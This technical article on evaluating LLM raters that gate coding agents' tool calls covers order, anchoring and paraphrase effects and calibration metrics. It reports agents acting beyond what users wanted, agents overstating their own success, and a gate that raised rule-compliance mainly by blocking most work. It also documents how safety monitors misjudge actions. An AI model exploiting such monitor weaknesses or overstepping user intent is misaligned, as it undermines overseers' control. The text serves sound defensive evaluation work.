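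*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why wording matters. It studies reward models, which score replies during training. Some reward models compute the score from how probable the reply's words are. Training such a model to give one reply a higher score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it, because the paraphrase consists of different tokens. Models that computed the score from their internal representation of the reply, or by answering a yes-or-no question about it, handled paraphrases and translations better. A rater that answers a question about an action is therefore less prone to this fault than one that scores the probability of the action's text.

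### Standard forms, predicted effects and averages

The most direct way to keep equivalent commands from getting different ratings is to convert them to one standard form before rating them. A program could replace short flags with long ones, write out full paths and separate the operation from its target. The rater would then receive both `rm -rf build/` and `rm --recursive --force ./build` as "recursive deletion, target `/home/ana/shop/build`, inside the project".

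Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a command checker on this principle. It removes outer layers, such as a shell that only launches another command, then normalizes quotation marks, parses the command and resolves its paths, following any links. Fixed rules then score the kind of operation, the path, known dangerous patterns and the command's structure. The checker distinguishes reading from writing, so displaying a system file scores low and adding a line to one scores high, though reading a file that holds passwords also scores high. Only commands with a middling score go to a language model, and 23 of the 549 test commands did.

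With the rules alone, the system caught 75.9% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the safe ones. Without the path analysis, it caught 52.7%, and its F1 score, which penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms, fell by 16.95 points. A Qwen3 model that judged each command directly caught 67.3% and wrongly flagged 11.3%. Much of the information about risk is in the paths, so a standard form must keep them. But these results measure detection, not how many flips between ordinary equivalent commands the conversion prevents.

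Standard forms also have an obvious limit. `python script.py` is already in its simplest form, and it reveals nothing about what the script does.

Rating a command's predicted effects would cover more cases. If the harness runs the command in a sandbox and gives the rater only a list of changed files, equivalent commands produce the same list and should get the same rating, apart from noise. But a sandbox misses effects on colleagues and customers. A model could predict the effects instead, but the command's wording might influence the prediction, so the developer would need to run the equivalent-command test on that step too. No study here measured whether either version reduces flips.

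Averaging ratings across paraphrases works best with paraphrased instructions, because a developer can write and check several versions once and reuse them for every action. As with averaging reruns, this can't correct a bias that all the versions share, and each version requires a separate request.

Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give all paraphrases of a text the same score. When that score was the mean, verdicts flipped less often between paraphrases, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points for the larger models and 1.3 for the smaller ones, apparently because training pushed all scores towards "safe". A target that often leaned towards the less safe scores raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Pinneri and Louizos didn't test averaging scores when rating, but their result suggests that a developer who does this should check whether it increases the number of missed dangers, as well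 as whether it lowers the flip rate.

For most teams, it is less work to keep one version of the instructions fixed and choose the threshold for it. Any edited version, even one that only corrects a comma, then counts as untested until it passes the same test.

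## Testing the effects of order and of earlier numbers

A rater's prompt often lists several actions, includes scored examples or carries over the rater's own earlier ratings. This context can change the rating of an action, such as a force-push to a shared branch, even though the action's effects are the same.

Suppose a rater that sees only the force-push gives it 6 out of 10, and the gate stops everything rated 6 or more. Four effects could move that rating:

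- **Position in a list.** The rater rates eight actions in one reply and gives the force-push a 6 when it comes second but a 5 when it comes last.
- **Place in a pair.** The rater calls the force-push riskier than a package installation when the force-push comes first, and less risky when it comes second.
- **Contrast.** The force-push gets an 8 among directory listings and a 4 among commands that destroy databases.
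- **Anchoring.** The force-push gets a 5 if the prompt's example has a score of 2, or if the rater has just given several 2s, and a 7 if those numbers are 8s.

Contrast and anchoring can cancel each other out. Listing the force-push with more dangerous actions makes it look milder, but the high ratings those actions receive may pull its rating up. A test that only compares whole lists could then miss both effects.

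Searches found no study that measures how order or earlier numbers affect ratings of agents' actions. The evidence comes from studies of models judging texts and a few studies of agents choosing between actions.

### A design that separates the effects

A developer can have the rater rate the same eight actions in eight different orders. The simplest way is to rotate the list, moving the first action to the end each time, so that each action occupies every position once. But if one of the actions is a force-push, the same action comes right before it in every order except the one where the force-push is first. A change in its rating could therefore come from its position or from what the rater has read and rated before it.

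A better set of orders requires no extra requests. If the actions are numbered 0 to 7, the first order is 0, 1, 7, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. Each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous order and replaces 8 with 0. Across the eight orders, each action occupies every position once and directly follows every other action once.

The effect of a position is the mean of the eight ratings given at that position minus the mean of all 64. Differences between the actions cancel, because each action is rated once in every position. Suppose the last position averages 3.5 and the overall mean is 4.0, so the effect is −0.5. If ratings of the same action vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean of eight has a standard error of 0.8/√8, or about 0.28, so the effect could be noise. Repeating the design five times reduces the standard error to about 0.13.

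To measure contrast, the developer puts the force-push among seven mild actions and then among seven dangerous ones. Each list has to be tested with the force-push first and with it last. When it is first, the rater has read the other actions but hasn't rated any of them, so only contrast can affect the rating. When it is last, the rater's earlier ratings can also affect it. The following averages are invented.

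| Place of the force-push | Mild companions | Dangerous companions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.5 | 4.5 | −3.0 |
| Last | 6.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 |

Contrast lowers the rating by 3 points, and the earlier ratings raise it by about 2. The second estimate is rougher because contrast may be weaker at the end of a list.

The test for anchoring on an example changes only the example's score (2, 5, 8 or none), and the rater rates each action separately. It measures the slope, which is the mean rating with an example score of 8 minus the mean with a score of 2, all divided by 6. It also measures the difference between ratings with and without an example score. Some of the shift may be reasonable, since an example that scores the deletion of a build folder as 8 implies a strict scale. A version with an irrelevant number, such as a ticket number, helps separate this reasonable adjustment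 from the effect of seeing any number.

For pairs, the rater compares the force-push with each of the other seven actions in both orders. The developer records how often the action listed first wins and how often the verdict changes with the order. Both figures are needed because a rater that favours the first action in some pairs and the second in others can have no overall lean but still change many verdicts. Comparing an action with itself can miss an effect of order. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges returned only ties for identical answers in either order, but order affected their verdicts once one answer displayed citations.

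With five repetitions, the list design takes 40 requests, the pairs 70, the contrast test 20 and the five versions of the example 200.

### First and second place in a pair

Researchers noticed position bias as soon as they began using models as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) defined it as a tendency to favour certain positions and found that most judges favoured the first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that the order of the answers could change the ranking of the models that wrote them.

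Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, with built-in reasoning switched off. It measured bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to one position. The bias was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were also among the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so rerunning the same order would have revealed almost nothing about its bias.

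For 16 of the judges, they also measured how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, using the MT-Bench pairs and a harder set, JudgeBench, in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Median of 16 judges | 9% | 17% |

By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped only 0.58 times as often on the harder set as on the easier one. Strong raters may therefore be more consistent on difficult pairs, although this evidence comes from only two models.

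Small models do much worse. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) found that swapping the order of each pair changed 32% to 50% of the verdicts that four open models with up to 8 billion parameters gave on JudgeBench. No verdict changed when 100 pairs were repeated in the original order, so noise can't explain the flips. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were correct 60% to 69% of the time, so agreement between the two orders is a weak sign that a verdict is correct.

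The position a model favours, and how strongly, can vary with what it is comparing. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of news summaries in both orders. It chose the second summary both times in 794 cases, and the first both times in only one. Yet the same model's bias was only 4.1 points on the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, but Yagubyan found that it preferred the first of two chatbot answers on 21 of 29 questions. A developer who wants to use a model to compare actions therefore has to measure its bias on actions.

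Position should matter most when two items are close, since the judge then has little else to base a verdict on. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that found this. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) tested it with pairs of research papers and found that verdicts were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, but the relationship was weak. Order may therefore still matter when two actions differ greatly in risk.

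Order also affects which action an agent picks. *History Anchors* (2026) reordered the options in a set of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's share of unsafe choices fell from 76% to 47%. In *The Default Trap* (2026), when tool-using agents had no plan to follow, reversing a list of options changed how often they picked one particular option by 63 to 98 percentage points. Choosing an action isn't the same as rating it, but these results suggest that order probably affects ratings too.

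### Position and companions in a list

The most thorough study of lists is *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), which had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 items per task, one at a time and in batches of 25. The models rated the harm in online comments, graded students' short answers and predicted the star ratings of reviews. Putting the same items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harm and grading, compared with 4% to 8% for trivial changes such as renaming the items' labels. Four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. The study didn't test frontier models in this way.

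None of this changed accuracy much. The AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, changed by at most 0.033 for the five smaller models. But the overall level of the ratings could change a lot. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it rated them one at a time and 31% in batches, so a threshold chosen for single ratings would have let many more comments through in batches.

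To find the cause of the variation between batches, the researchers separately changed the order of an item's neighbours, the item's position and the set of neighbours. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation, and the item's position for 9% to 32%. The set of neighbours accounted for about 15% on average, excluding its interaction with position. Plain rotation therefore isn't enough, because it hardly changes the order of the neighbours.

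They also edited the models' replies midway. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. So both contrast with the neighbours and the model's own earlier ratings may affect its decisions, though the edits didn't test whether dangerous neighbours raise or lower a rating. An experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), which Xie and Alanwar cite, found a contrast effect in judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search.

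On the star ratings, which were easy to predict, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of decisions. Most of a coding agent's actions are probably just as clear, so new batches should mainly affect decisions about less clear actions, like the force-push. Even when a model is confident about such an action, its decision may change with the batch. On harm and grading, new batches changed 6% to 21% of the decisions that a model had been sure about when it saw the item alone.

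Rating several items together can also improve the ratings. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated gains and losses of different sizes, and the strength of the ratings grew roughly as size^ρ. When the models rated each outcome separately, ρ was 0.16 to 0.20, so a loss ten times as large got a rating only about 1.5 times as strong. When they rated several outcomes together, ρ was 0.87 to 0.98, so the rating was 7 to 10 times as strong. A model that rates one action at a time may likewise fail to distinguish losing a file from losing a database.

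### Example scores and earlier ratings

Stureborg and colleagues had already seen anchoring when a model scored several qualities of a summary in one reply. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score from a previous review has the same effect. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with these details than without them. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by less than 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of scores that reached the acceptance threshold of 4 fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

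The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the earlier score, because the attempt number appeared along with it. The size of the earlier score sometimes made no difference. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. A test therefore needs to measure both how much the new score changes with the earlier one and how it compares with the score given when no earlier score is shown.

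A conversation that contains the model's own earlier verdicts has a similar effect. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about code, comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The history changed the model's usual answer in 15.3% of cases overall, and in 29.3% when the question was whether code was ready for production. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. A balanced mix of yes and no shifted the answers nearly as much as a history that was mostly no, so the presence of a history may matter more than its content.

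Code review was the task least affected by earlier scores in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, where the average shift was only 0.05 points, but the most affected in Temkit's. People agreed poorly on which of Temkit's code samples were borderline, so the question may have been vague. Neither result is a safe guide to how earlier scores would affect ratings of shell commands.

Examples in the instructions can also affect a judge's results. Li, Dou and colleagues found that the score attached to a reference answer substantially affected the distribution of a judge's scores. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) changed the balance of yes and no among the examples given to a judge of answers about videos, and found that this could inflate the results but not lower them. Drawing a different set of examples changed the results by up to 18 percentage points,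 so changing an example counts as editing the instructions.

*ToolSafe* (2026) provides the closest evidence on tool calls. When an agent's history contained a planted instruction, many guard models classified its harmless calls as unsafe. This shows that earlier text can change how a later call is classified, although it isn't anchoring on a number, and some suspicion is reasonable after an attack.

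### What the remedies cost

| Method for eight actions | Requests | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One list, rated once | 1 | Order, companions and earlier ratings |
| Nine random orders of the list | 9 | Companions, and some of the effect of order |
| Every pair in both orders | 56 | Contrast within each pair |
| Each action in a separate request | 8 | Examples in the instructions |
| Separate requests with fixed reference actions | 8 | The references, which are the same for every action |

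Rating each item in a separate request is the best default, because the rating can't then depend on what else is in the list. For a list of eight, this takes eight requests, while rating the whole list in nine random orders takes nine. Reordering also leaves much of the effect of the other items in place. When Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict over nine orders of each batch, 52% to 60% of the changes in verdict between batches remained. Even the majority over 15 different batches disagreed with the separate rating on 8% to 18% of items. This doesn't mean that separate ratings are more accurate, and in some cases the batch majority matched the human labels more often.

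Rating each action in a separate request need not cost much more than rating several in a list, because many providers charge less for instructions they have already processed and stored. If the instructions have S tokens, each action has L, and stored tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price, a separate request costs as much as c × S + L input tokens at the normal price. A list of k actions costs S/k + L per action if its instructions are not stored. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 100 per action, c = 0.1 and k = 8, the cost per action is 300 tokens for separate requests and 350 for the list, or 125 for the list if its instructions are stored too. Some providers store only longer instructions, and all the shared text has to come before the action.

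When a judge compares a pair, asking in both orders exposes verdicts that depend on position. The benefit varies by judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), asking in both orders improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's results by 4.7 percentage points, but the gains for three other judges were too small to distinguish from chance. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates that about 88% of one Gemma judge's choices followed the first position. Such a judge will mostly contradict itself when the order is swapped, and a gate should treat those pairs as undecided and use single ratings or a person's judgment instead.

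Fixed reference actions don't remove contrast or anchoring, but they influence every rating in the same way. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses the same scored example for all the answers to a question, and compares good examples, bad examples and one of each. For a gate, one mild and one dangerous reference would show the rater both ends of the scale. The references add tokens but no requests, and the developer has to choose the threshold with them in the prompt.

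Telling the rater to ignore earlier numbers is easy but unreliable, so leaving the earlier rating out of the prompt is safer. In a test with GPT-4.1, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a numeric score shifted by 0.46 points with such a warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the shift to 0.63. On a task that sorted marketing messages into three classes, though, the warning prevented a wrong earlier label from lowering accuracy.

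### Actions that are dangerous only in combination

Rating each action in isolation can miss harm that results from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup and then drops the production table. Either action alone would leave a copy of the customer records, but together they destroy the records permanently. A rater that sees each command separately might give both a moderate rating.

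The rater therefore needs a record of what has already happened, but not its earlier ratings. A harness can send each action in a new request with a short list of relevant facts, such as "the agent deleted the only backup at 14:05". If the agent proposes both commands at once, the rater should also rate the whole plan, which takes one more request. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) builds scenarios in which a change in the situation reverses which action is safe. It gives some judges only the action and another the full situation, and treats the fully informed judge's performance as the upper limit of what a judge could catch.

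Adding a history to a request brings back some of the influence that separate requests remove, so the developer should also test how the history affects ratings. An unrelated fact in the history, such as an earlier directory listing, should leave the rating of `DROP TABLE customers` within the noise floor, but the deletion of the backup should raise it.

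## Checking whether ratings track harm

Tests of repetition, wording and order compare a model's ratings only with each other. To check whether the ratings track harm, a developer has to compare them with recorded outcomes.

In the invented data below, a rater stated the probability that each of 10,000 actions would cause harm. The gate blocked none of them, so every outcome is known.

| Stated risk | Actions | Harms | Harm rate | 95% confidence interval |
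|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 20% | 700 | 14 | 2% | 1% to 3% |
| 50% | 200 | 16 | 8% | 5% to 13% |
| 90% | 100 | 32 | 32% | 24% to 42% |
| All | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | |

These ratings are informative but far too high. The harm rate rises from each group to the next, so a higher rating means more danger. But the actions caused only 80 harms, when they would have caused about 780 if the stated probabilities were right.

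### Ranking harmful actions above harmless ones

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of discrimination, or how well ratings separate harmful actions from harmless ones. The curve plots the share of harmful actions that a gate stops against the share of harmless ones it stops, for every possible threshold. This area equals the chance that a random harmful action has a higher rating than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5.

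The invented data contain 80 × 9,920 = 793,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless action. The harmful action has the higher rating in 595,700 pairs, and the two ratings are tied in 176,400. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (595,700 + 88,200) / 793,600, or about 0.86.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a monotone distortion, which changes the numbers but keeps their order, leaves it unchanged. AUROC would still be 0.86 if the rater stated the observed harm rate for each of the four groups. It would also be 0.86 if the rater stated 96%, 97%, 98% and 99%, although nearly every harmless action would then be given a 96% chance of harm.

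*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) shows that scores can rank situations well by safety even when the threshold for separating them is useless. The researchers computed safety scores from language models' internal activations rather than from written ratings. For a Qwen model, the scores separated safe from unsafe situations with an AUROC of 1.000. But with a threshold carried over from another setting, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) was 0.500, which is chance. Moving only the threshold raised it to 0.972. Written ratings can fail in the same way.

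Like the intraclass correlation, AUROC rises when the log contains many easy cases. If the agent lists directories another 90,000 times and the rater correctly gives each listing 0%, AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.99, although the rater is no better at telling a harmful force-push from a harmless one. AUROC is more informative when calculated separately for the kinds of action that the gate might stop.

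### Comparing stated risk with observed harm

A reliability diagram plots the harm rate of each group of actions against the risk the rater stated for it. Ratings are well calibrated where points fall on the diagonal and overstate the risk where points fall below it. All four points in the invented data fall below the diagonal. The first two are hard to tell apart from zero on linear axes, so logarithmic axes work better when harm is rare.

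Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated and observed risk:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |p_k − h_k|

Here n_k is the number of actions in group k, N the total, p_k the average stated risk and h_k the harm rate.

| Stated risk | Gap, in percentage points | Share of actions | Contribution to ECE | Stated risk divided by harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
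| 5% | 4.8 | 90% | 0.043 | 25 |
| 20% | 18 | 7% | 0.013 | 10 |
| 50% | 42 | 2% | 0.008 | 6 |
| 90% | 58 | 1% | 0.006 | 3 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.07, which looks small for a rater that overstates risk almost tenfold. ECE measures the gap in percentage points, and for 90% of the actions the gap is under five points, even though the stated risk is 25 times too high. The top group has a 58-point gap but adds little to the total because it contains few actions. A rater that always answered 0% would have an ECE of only 0.008, even though it would never stop an action. Adding the 90,000 extra directory listings would also cut the invented rater's ECE to 0.007.

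To avoid being misled, a developer can also report ECE for the actions near or above the threshold. ECE is 0.47 for the 300 actions rated 50% or more. The ratio of expected to observed harms, 780 to 80, is just as informative and easier to explain.

Some scales rule out good calibration from the start. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which extracts facts from police reports of car crashes, proves that a model with a fixed set of possible answers can't be calibrated if the event is rarer than

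smallest answer above zero × share of cases with an answer above zero

The invented rater's lowest answer is 5%, but only 0.8% of the actions it rates cause harm, so it can't be calibrated however it assigns its four answers. If it could also answer 0%, it would have to give that answer for at least 84% of actions to be calibrated. A scale for rare harm therefore needs answers such as 0.1% and 1%.

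A rater can also look well calibrated overall because its errors cancel out. Suppose it assigns a 15% risk of harm to each of 100 package installations, 4 of which cause harm, and to each of 100 force-pushes, 25 of which do. The combined harm rate is 14.5%, close to the stated 15%, but the rater overstates the risk of the installations nearly fourfold and understates the risk of the force-pushes.

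### The Brier score and the rater that always gives the base rate

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better on this measure. The invented rater scores about 0.018, which is worse than the 0.0079 scored by a rater that assigns every action the base rate of 0.8%, regardless of what the action is.

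Murphy's decomposition explains the result. If w_k is the share of actions in group k and h is the overall harm rate, then

Brier = Σ w_k × (p_k − h_k)² − Σ w_k × (h_k − h)² + h × (1 − h)

The first term, 0.0112, measures miscalibration. The second, 0.0011, measures how far the groups' harm rates differ from the overall rate, so it is larger when a rater separates dangerous actions from safe ones. The third, 0.0079, depends only on how common harm is. The invented rater's exaggerated numbers worsen its score about ten times as much as separating the actions improves it.

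For the rater that always gives the base rate, the first two terms are both zero and AUROC is 0.5. Like the rater in the opening example that answered 24% every time, it is perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate, so the invented rater is still the better starting point. If a developer recalibrated the invented rater by replacing its four stated risks with the observed harm rates, the first term would fall to zero, the Brier score would fall to 0.0068, and AUROC would stay at 0.86. Recalibration can't add discrimination to a rater that has none.

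### Real outcomes that were not harms

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, ran these checks on 17 models that are now several generations old. They turned people's answers to a US Census Bureau survey into short descriptions and asked the models, among other things, whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The ten facts in a description don't settle that question, so a good model has to give probabilities between 0 and 1. Most earlier tests used questions with one right answer, for which an accurate model should be nearly certain.

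They obtained each probability in two ways. In the first, they offered answers A and B and read the models' token probabilities, averaged over both orders of the options. In the second, they asked for a number between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a conventional statistical model, on data from 1.5 million people. All the results below are for the income question, tested on 160,000 people. Instruction-tuned models are base models trained further to follow instructions.

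| Model | ECE, A or B | AUROC, A or B | ECE, number | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.90 | | |

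The models ranked people well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. The instruction-tuned Gemma 7B was the extreme case, with an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.61 on the A-or-B question. It put nearly everyone in the high-income group with high confidence, so only 37% of its answers were right.

On the A-or-B question, base models kept their probabilities too close to 50%, while instruction-tuned models often put theirs too close to 0% or 100%. On average, Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points before instruction tuning and overconfident by 22 after it, with no gain in AUROC. Even when given only a person's race and place of birth, which provide little basis for confidence, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x7B spread its answers much more widely than the base version did.

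Asking instruction-tuned models for a number usually improved their calibration but slightly lowered their AUROC. This fits the earlier evidence that written probabilities can be better calibrated than token probabilities, while token probabilities separate cases better. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the five census questions, but the model varied by question, so the results don't give developers a single model to trust.

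Cruz and colleagues also found that errors differed between groups of people. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, Mixtral 8x22B estimated that chance as 17 percentage points lower on average for Black people than for Asian people. Plotting a separate reliability diagram for each kind of action can show whether a gate's risk ratings have similar differences.

This is a proper test of calibration because incomes are real outcomes. But the levels of error may not be the same for harmful tool calls. High incomes are common and census data describe them in detail, while a harmful tool call is rare and depends on facts about one project.

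More recent work tests agents' forecasts of their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but completed 22% of their tasks. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found three methods overconfident but useful for ranking. It proposes that agents are overconfident because they tend to justify actions they have already committed to.

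These agents understated the chance that something would go wrong, the opposite of the invented rater's error. A developer can't assume that a model's risk ratings err on the side of caution, especially when the agent is rating its own actions. But task failure is different from harm, since an agent can fail without damaging anything or destroy a colleague's work while completing its task.

Models do better when they have observed rates to work from. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated how successful an agent would be on cybersecurity benchmarks, given other agents' results, and their expected calibration error was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Putting the known harm rates of similar actions in a rater's prompt might help for the same reason, but the study didn't test that.

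### Guard models and labelled text

Research on guard models is more directly about harm. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of these models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, using 12 datasets of requests and replies already labeled safe or unsafe. They took each model's confidence from its token probabilities.

Average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard on requests, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Liu and colleagues note that researchers usually regard an ECE above 10% as poor. That convention makes sense for datasets with many unsafe texts, but under it the invented rater's ECE of 7% would be acceptable.

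Calibration error also varies widely around the averages. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another. It classified requests written to get around safety training very well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 34.9%.

Two tests suggest that some of the error comes from biases unrelated to the text being rated. In the first, Liu and colleagues gave the guard models a single space in place of a request. WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5%, and one of the Aegis guard models put it at 29.4%. In the second, the reply was blank and the request before it was either safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply a 62.9% chance of being safe after a safe request and 16.4% after an unsafe one. A developer can run similar tests on a gate by asking it to rate the risk of an empty command, and of `ls` after an alarming request.

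Newer guard models are not clearly better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports these averages over seven datasets:

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B, the study's own model | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |

Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Unlike squared error, which can't exceed 1, log loss has no upper limit, and a correct label given a probability of 0.01% adds 9.2 to the total before averaging. Llama Guard 4's high log loss therefore points to some wrong verdicts given with near certainty, which have little effect on ECE and the Brier score. For a gate, these errors would be dangerous commands rated as having almost no risk.

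Liu and colleagues calculate ECE differently from the formula above, and the difference matters for a gate. They group cases by the model's confidence in its verdict, whether the verdict is "harmful" or "safe". Suppose a rater states a 90% risk for 100 actions, of which 32 cause harm, and a 10% risk for 900 actions, of which 9 do. It is 90% confident in all 1,000 verdicts, and 923 are right, so ECE by confidence is only 0.02. Measured against the harm rate, ECE is 0.14. The first figure is lower because it pools the two sets of actions, so the rater's overconfidence in its "harmful" verdicts offsets its underconfidence in its "safe" ones.

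All these results are measured against annotators' labels. A guard model with an ECE of zero would predict perfectly how often annotators call a text unsafe, but the datasets don't record whether the text harms anyone.

### Ratings and decisions about agents' actions

Most tests on tool calls also use labels, and they count errors instead of measuring calibration. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a model gives each tool call a risk score between 0 and 1. In one benchmark, the method wrongly flagged 36.7% of the benign cases and missed 3.9% of the risky ones. The prompt defines the scores in words, with 0.3 to 0.6 meaning "moderate risk", so a score of 0.4 is not an estimate of the probability of harm.

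Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has the most realistic data of this kind. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's own staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or a later review had flagged it, so this test also compares the classifier with human labels, though people assigned these labels with real work at stake. The dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers were also only labeled as dangerous. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of them, but none of the commands ever ran.

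The probability that a blocked action is dangerous depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on error rates like these. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous. If one action in 100 were dangerous, the same error rates would make that share 68%.

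*Shall We Approve?* compares decisions with what commands did when they ran. It includes 102 dangerous tasks in which a project's own tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A rater that is shown only the request and the command must give both twins the same rating, apart from noise, so its AUROC on these tasks can't be better than 0.5. It could still be perfectly calibrated by answering 50% every time.

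*Shall We Approve?* found that an approver that saw the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it also received a report of the command's observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. When a model predicted the effects instead, the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. For commands like these, observing the effects helped more than reasoning further about the text. The harmful commands destroyed real files, but in test containers. The approver attached a confidence to each decision, but the published comparison covers only whether it blocked or allowed the command.

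*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions against recorded runs. Seven models judged whether an agent's proposed action, or one of its next few actions, would break a safety rule in office-style workflows or household tasks. Accuracy often stayed high while the models missed many of the risky actions. This can happen when risky actions are rare. On the synthetic data, calling every action safe would be 99.2% accurate. Several models also missed many more risks when they had to predict further ahead, although their accuracy hardly changed. The predictions were yes or no, so their calibration can't be measured, and a broken rule may not have led to damage.

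Zhao and colleagues also found that a gate can improve safety even when its predictions are wrong. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, a score for respecting safety boundaries rose from 76.8 without predictions to 85.1 with a gate that used them. When the researchers inverted the predictions, the score rose further, to 90.1, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent can break fewer rules by getting less done, so a drop in incidents after a team installs a gate is weak evidence that the gate's ratings track harm.

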